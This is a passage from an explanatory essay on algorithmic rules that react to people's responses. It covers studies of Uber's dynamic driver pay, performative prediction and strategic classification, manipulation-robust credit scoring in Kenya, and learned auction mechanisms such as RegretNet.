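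Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Drivers in workshops run by Binns and colleagues suspected that refusing trips led to fewer offers. "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not," one said. Among the 114, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more trips. One would expect the opposite if Uber had simply been paying less to drivers who accept everything. But the differences were small, and accepting more trips also reduces waiting.

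The new rule made drivers' experience less useful, at least for a time. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips to predict pay in the next, using more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored it with R², where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, and one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. So the new pay was predictable given data on enough trips, though a single driver has data on far fewer than the researchers did.

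Binns and colleagues are cautious about attributing cause, because the volunteers may have been unhappier with Uber than most drivers, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed during the same period. The study found that drivers did worse after dynamic pricing began, but it doesn't show that an algorithm learned how little they would accept.

### The American figures and Uber's replies

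In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60, or 55%, before tips. The average mixes several pay systems, because Uber doesn't publish when it changes them in each place.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed about 50,000 trips by three drivers. The drivers kept 80–85% of fares in the early years and about 60% after Uber cut their pay in 2019. After upfront pricing arrived in 2022, fares rose faster than pay. By 2026 Uber was keeping more than half of fares in some cities. The drivers worked in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest of the country. Sherman did not examine Lyft.

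Uber disputes Sherman's estimates and puts its average share at 21% for the third quarter of 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. The figures differ partly because Uber deducts insurance and payments to third parties before it calculates its share.

Sherman used 100 nearly identical 60-mile trips by one driver to question those deductions. Uber's reported insurance and operating costs for these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, time and type of service didn't explain the range, but the reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more or the driver earned less. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is "pricing workers".

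Sherman's pattern is what one would see if Uber's reported "costs" were partly whatever was left over after the driver's pay and Uber's reported share. Suppose a passenger pays $100, the driver gets $50, and Uber reports $20 as its share and the remaining $30 as costs. If Uber cuts the driver's pay by $10 and reports the same share, the reported costs rise to $40. If so, that would be a good reason to distrust Uber's 21%. But all 100 trips had the same driver, so they can't show whether Uber offers less to people who accept less.

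Passengers have a similar dispute with Uber. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found in June 2026 that Uber and Lyft charged customers very different prices for the same rides. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) replied that these were different trips and that changing market conditions, "not personalization", explained the prices.

A court may examine the drivers' side of this. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven European countries. The group claims that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). It also alleges that the pay system breaches privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). Uber's records of refused offers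 would be more informative than its records of completed trips, because they could show whether accepting a low offer leads to another low offer.

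## Methods for training rules that anticipate the response

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a rule with people's reactions in mind. Most are meant to correct an incorrect model of the participants. They do much less to fix an objective that is a poor proxy for its purpose, and only some help when participants can change the inputs.

The simplest setting is *strategic classification*, in which an institution announces a rule for sorting people, and those people spend money or effort to change what the rule measures. For example, loan applicants might open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. The standard model assumes that this changes the score but not the applicant's reliability. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that, under this assumption, gaming harms the lender only when an unreliable applicant gets a loan. If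 a reliable applicant games the score and gets a loan, the lender has still made the right decision.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts this into a broader framework, where the data can depend on the rule for any reason. It distinguishes *stable* rules from *optimal* ones, which are easy to confuse. A stable rule is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same rule. An optimal rule gives the best results once people have responded to it.

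### Stable and optimal rules

Suppose a lender wants credit limits to match people's reliability, which is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the rest. Before anyone has a reason to game it, a score based on phone use reveals reliability exactly. The lender multiplies each score by a weight w to set the limit. Half the applicants of each kind know how to raise their scores, and they do so by 2w points, since a larger weight makes the effort more worthwhile. The lender compares each score with the average, so these applicants look w points better than they are and the others look w points worse. The average squared error is then

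(1 − w)² + w⁴.

A weight of 1 fits the original data perfectly, but once people respond, its error is 1, the same as if the lender had ignored the score. Retraining on data produced under weight w gives a new weight of 1/(1 + w²), so the lender's weight moves from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. That is the stable rule, but a weight of 0.59 has a lower error. The last two columns show the results if the same people can raise their scores three times as far.

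| Rule | Weight (gaming adds 2w) | Error | Weight (gaming adds 6w) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit to the original data | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 9.00 |
| Stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, also conclude that the optimal rule gives manipulable data less weight than the stable rule does. When a prediction helps bring about its own outcome, the optimal weight can be larger than the stable one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable weight is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal weight is μ/(1 − 2ε), where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable weight is 0.25 and the optimal weight is 0.33.

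The lender can keep the optimal weight of 0.59 only by not retraining. Retraining once on data collected at that weight would give 0.74, and repeated retraining would lead back to 0.68, undoing the benefit of anticipating the response.

### When retraining settles down

With the stronger gaming in the table, the lender never reaches the stable rule by retraining. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13, with an average error of 3.0, three times the error from ignoring the score. A high weight leads to so much gaming that the score looks nearly useless in the next data set, so the lender lowers the weight. People then have little reason to game, the score looks excellent again, and the lender raises the weight.

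Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule, γ is how sharply the objective penalises a move away from the best rule, and β is how fast the objective's slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting rules by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten retrainings shrink the distance by a factor of about a thousand. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists them all as requirements for the guarantee.

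Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the lending example, training on the last two rounds together stops the alternation and brings the weight to 0.40.

Convergence does not guarantee a good result, however. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible rule. In business terms, suppose an exchange sets a service level w, which takes w²/2 in spending, earns w per order and attracts 0.75w orders. At w = 1 its profit is 0.25. A system that treats those 0.75 orders as fixed recommends cutting w to 0.75, which attracts fewer orders and leads to another cut. Spending and profit both shrink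 towards zero, although each retraining is correct for the latest data.

Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the rule changes the data, then choosing the best rule under that estimate. This needs far less data than general trial-and-error search when the response has a simple form, such as a shift proportional to the change in the rule. But the estimate is itself a model of the participants and can be wrong.

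### Mixing several rules

Sometimes no stable rule exists. If everyone does one thing when the rule sets a number above one half and the opposite when it sets the number below, retraining can jump back and forth forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a learner can avoid this by choosing at random among the rules it has tried. If it is a no-regret learner, the mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single rule would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. Finding a single stable rule can be computationally intractable even when one exists.

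The guarantee can hold without assumptions because it is so weak. Stability spares a rule-setter endless revisions but does not protect it from a participant who has misled it. By this standard, the seller who searched for a buyer's price used an almost perfectly stable mixture of prices even when he earned 9 cents from a buyer who would have paid $80.

Randomising also treats similar people differently for no reason they can see. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that a stable mixture of rules can be reduced to a single stable rule, but only under restrictive conditions like those that make ordinary retraining converge.

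### The reinforcement-learning version

A credit score sorts each applicant once, but a trading delay or a fare also affects which situations arise later. In *performative reinforcement learning*, the rule changes both the rewards and the probability of moving from one situation to another.

Mixing rules is less effective here. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two standards. A mixture is locally stable if no change looks worthwhile when each situation is weighted by how often the current rules reach it. It is globally stable if no other rule, however different, would do better in the environments that the current rules produce. Mandal gives an algorithm that reaches local stability whatever the response, but also an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. The local test gives little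 weight to situations that the current rules rarely reach, even though a much better rule might lead directly to them.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that changing the rule alters the chances of moving between situations by at most ε. Even then, the learner can fall short by up to about γε/(1 − γ)³, ignoring constants, where γ is the discount on future rewards. If γ is 0.99 and each reward is at most 1, the total reward can't exceed 100. The guarantee is then uninformative unless ε is below roughly one in ten thousand, so it is of little use for a system that plans far ahead among responsive people.

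Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal rule instead. Their algorithm tries small variations on the current rule, measures the reward after the environment has responded, and adjusts the rule in the direction that increases the reward. It was the first algorithm proven to find the optimal rule in polynomial time. The proof requires that the response be smooth and that every situation come up often enough. The objective must also include a bonus for random behaviour that is large compared with the size of the response.

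The surcharge example violates the smoothness condition, because revenue falls to zero as soon as traders split their orders. The bonus for randomness is also a problem, because it changes the objective. A rule that is optimal with a large bonus may be poor by the designers' real standard.

### Measuring how people will respond

Designers can pay some people to try to game a rule instead of waiting for it to happen. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this in Kenya, where many lenders base credit decisions on how applicants use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use and recruited 1,557 people to install it.

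To measure how easy each habit was to change, the app in some weeks offered a randomly chosen payment for changing one habit, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only half a person more. Complicated measures, such as variation in call length, were harder to change than simple averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

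The researchers then chose the weights β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the right decision for a person, x the person's usual behaviour, and C the estimated cost of changing it. The term C⁻¹β is the predicted gaming, and it depends on the weights themselves. The lending example is a version of this with one input. A standard method called LASSO also reduces weights, but it first drops the inputs that predict least, even if they are the hardest to manipulate. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse the bias that such methods suffer when people later manipulate inputs that were honest in the training data.

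In the final test, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The rules that anticipated gaming were more accurate on average than the standard ones, and their advantage grew when people knew how the rules worked. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the later version of the study, reports that disclosure made the standard rules perform 23% worse and the rules that anticipated gaming 9.3% worse.

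This is rare evidence from real people with money at stake, and it suggests that a rule can work without being secret. But the rules were weak even before anyone gamed them, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The experiment is therefore better evidence about limiting the damage from gaming than about making good decisions. The method also assumes that the tricks people use later will resemble those the researchers paid for. The researchers held focus groups to find the most effective tricks and told participants about them, which helps, but people in a market with large sums at stake have longer to search for others.

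### Training against artificial exploiters

When a trial like the one in Kenya is impractical, designers can train a rule against artificial participants that look for the best response to it. In the surcharge example, artificial traders who could open second accounts would have exposed the flaw before launch, and the system would have chosen a 25-cent surcharge.

The result's reliability depends on which actions the designers allow and how well training searches for the best one. If the artificial traders can't open accounts, or if training stops before they learn to, the $1 surcharge still looks safe. Finding no exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

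The exploiters' goal also affects which rule the system learns. A trader who wants to save money splits orders only when the savings exceed the surcharge, but a saboteur who only wants to reduce the exchange's revenue would open a second account at any surcharge. Training against ten saboteurs would therefore make every surcharge appear ineffective. Training against self-interested exploiters can also make a rule too cautious. If only three of the ten real traders would split their orders, a $1 surcharge would raise $140 from the other seven, while the rule trained against ten perfect optimisers would raise $50.

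Real participants often have to learn too. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating them as part of a fixed environment is valid only while they stay the same, so it fails when everyone is learning at once. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied participants who are no-regret learners instead of instant optimisers. They proved that a rule-setter can still reach its best rule if it changes the rule slowly enough for participants to adapt between updates.

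Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, consider a participant whose rewards are hidden. Their main example is an electricity company that pays a battery operator to reserve storage for the grid. The company sees which option the operator chooses but not what the operator earns, and the operator is still learning which options pay. The company usually offers the smallest payment it estimates will be enough, and occasionally experiments. Its average loss per round shrinks towards zero for a wide range of learning methods, as long as the operator's mistakes become rare.

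The proof also assumes that the operator isn't trying to learn how the company sets its payments. A patient operator who understood the system could reject adequate offers to make the company think it needed to pay more, as buyers can do with a seller who learns what price to charge. The guarantee therefore applies better to inexperienced participants than to those who try to manipulate the system.

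### Auctions designed by neural networks

A seller can avoid having to predict gaming by using an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. Finding one that also earns a lot is difficult. Economists know the most profitable auction of this kind for a single item, but for several items they know it only in special cases.

In 2019 Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, a neural network that takes in bids and determines who gets each item and what they pay. Training maximises revenue minus a penalty for *regret*, defined as the most that a bidder could gain by lying. To measure regret, the program adjusts sample bidders' bids in small steps to search for profitable lies.

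A weak search for profitable misreports underestimates regret. Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 cents. The network charges 60 cents to anyone who bids at least that much but, by an accident of training, sells for 10 cents to anyone who bids between 20 and 22 cents. Small changes to an honest bid leave the bidder's gain at 20 cents, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow and returns a regret of zero. A bid of 21 cents would gain the bidder 70 cents, so the true regret is 50 cents.

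One test had a single buyer and two items, and the buyer's value for each item was equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1. The best truthful auction is a price list that charges 67 cents for either item or 86 cents for both, which earns 54.9 cents on average. RegretNet earned 55.4 cents, with an average regret below a tenth of a cent. Since no truthful auction can earn that much on average, the extra half cent must come from sampling error or from sales to buyers who would have gained by lying.

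Other networks are truthful by construction. RochetNet, from the same researchers, learns a price list like the one above. The buyer picks the entry that is best for her, and nothing she says can change the list, so she has no reason to lie. With several bidders, one approach is to choose the outcome with the highest weighted total of bids and charge each bidder for her effect on the others. Such auctions are always truthful, but many truthful auctions do not take this form. With two bidders and two items, the best auction of this kind in the RegretNet study earned 86.2 cents, compared with 87.8 for RegretNet. GemNet, which Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes introduced in 2024, learns a separate price list for each bidder that depends only on the other bidders' bids. It then adjusts the prices so that two bidders never choose the same item.

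Designs that are truthful by construction are also more reliable when the market changes. If bidders start to value the items differently, a fixed price list may earn less, but honesty remains the best strategy. RegretNet's regret was low when measured on bidders like those in its sample, but it may be higher for others. Neither kind of design deals with people who bid under several names, or with a seller who uses honest bids to set later prices.

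Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, studied a seller who uses reinforcement learning to learn the effects of a series of decisions. The seller charges each buyer for the loss that the buyer's presence causes the others. Calculating this charge requires knowing what the seller would have done without that buyer, a policy the seller never carries out. The algorithm therefore first explores widely without trying to earn anything. Total losses grow with the number of rounds T as T^(2/3), and no algorithm can do better. Ignoring constants, the average loss after a million rounds is 1% a round, compared with 0.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Truthfulness holds only in the long run, because a buyer may gain by lying early on, although the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

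### The speed of updates

Engineers can also limit what a learning system does without improving how it learns, for example by choosing how often it updates its rule. Zrnic and colleagues showed that the update frequency can determine whether the system or the participants lead. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they will choose the emails that do best after it has retrained. With surge pricing at Reagan National, drivers likewise moved first and the fare reacted.

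Fast updates let participants lead, which can be better for both sides. Zrnic and colleagues proved this for a common type of classifier, where people can change their features but not their true category. But slow updates let a rule-setter with a good model of participants commit to the optimal rule.

Delays work less well against patient people, as in the theory of repeated sales. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model users who care about where the system ends up and not how long it takes to get there, so delays are unlikely to stop them. They also found that data from such users can mislead a platform that uses it to train a different algorithm, and that a more flexible model can even make the platform worse off. They propose designing algorithms that people have no reason to mislead, which means including the users' interests in the objective.

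### Limits, trials and better inputs

Hard limits on the rule, like Nasdaq's on its waiting time, don't require a model of the participants. They restrict the damage from a bad objective, a bad forecast or a manipulated input, but they don't help the system choose well within the limits. They also rely on small changes in the rule having small effects, which isn't true of a surcharge close to the point where traders split their orders. Designers can also limit how far a rule moves at each update, as in HCMD-zero.

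A trial with a control group can reveal responses that nobody predicted, if participants have as much reason to respond as they would after a full launch. Suppose the exchange tests its $1 surcharge on a random tenth of each trader's orders above the threshold. Each trader expects to pay $2, less than the $5 of paperwork needed to open a second account, so nobody opens one. The test raises $20, and the exchange forecasts $200 from a full launch. But at full launch each trader would owe $20, so they all split their orders between two accounts and the surcharge raises nothing. If the exchange instead tests the surcharge on every order above the threshold from one trader in ten, that trader splits the orders and the exchange correctly forecasts zero revenue.

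Testing one participant at a time would miss the log-offs at Reagan National, which paid only when drivers acted together. To detect them, a trial would have to cover a whole market and last long enough for drivers to discover the tactic. Trials also can't correct a poor objective. If the exchange measures only revenue, a successful trial shows only that revenue rose.

The remaining option is to change what the rule measures. Inputs that are hard to change reduce gaming, but they also burden honest people who have to change them to keep up. It is better to use inputs that people can improve only by doing something useful. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that an institution can align its incentives with people's by using features that cause the outcome it cares about. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*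 (2026) studies rules that lead people to make real improvements as well as to game the rule. For example, a test of general knowledge may lead students to study, in which case a higher score reflects real learning.

An exchange could apply this by paying rebates only for orders that other traders can see. Kenny's hidden orders would then have earned no rebate, and traders who wanted one would have had to show others a price. But the exchange has to know which behaviour produces the benefit it wants. A visible order for a single contract would also qualify, and Kenny used such orders as bait.
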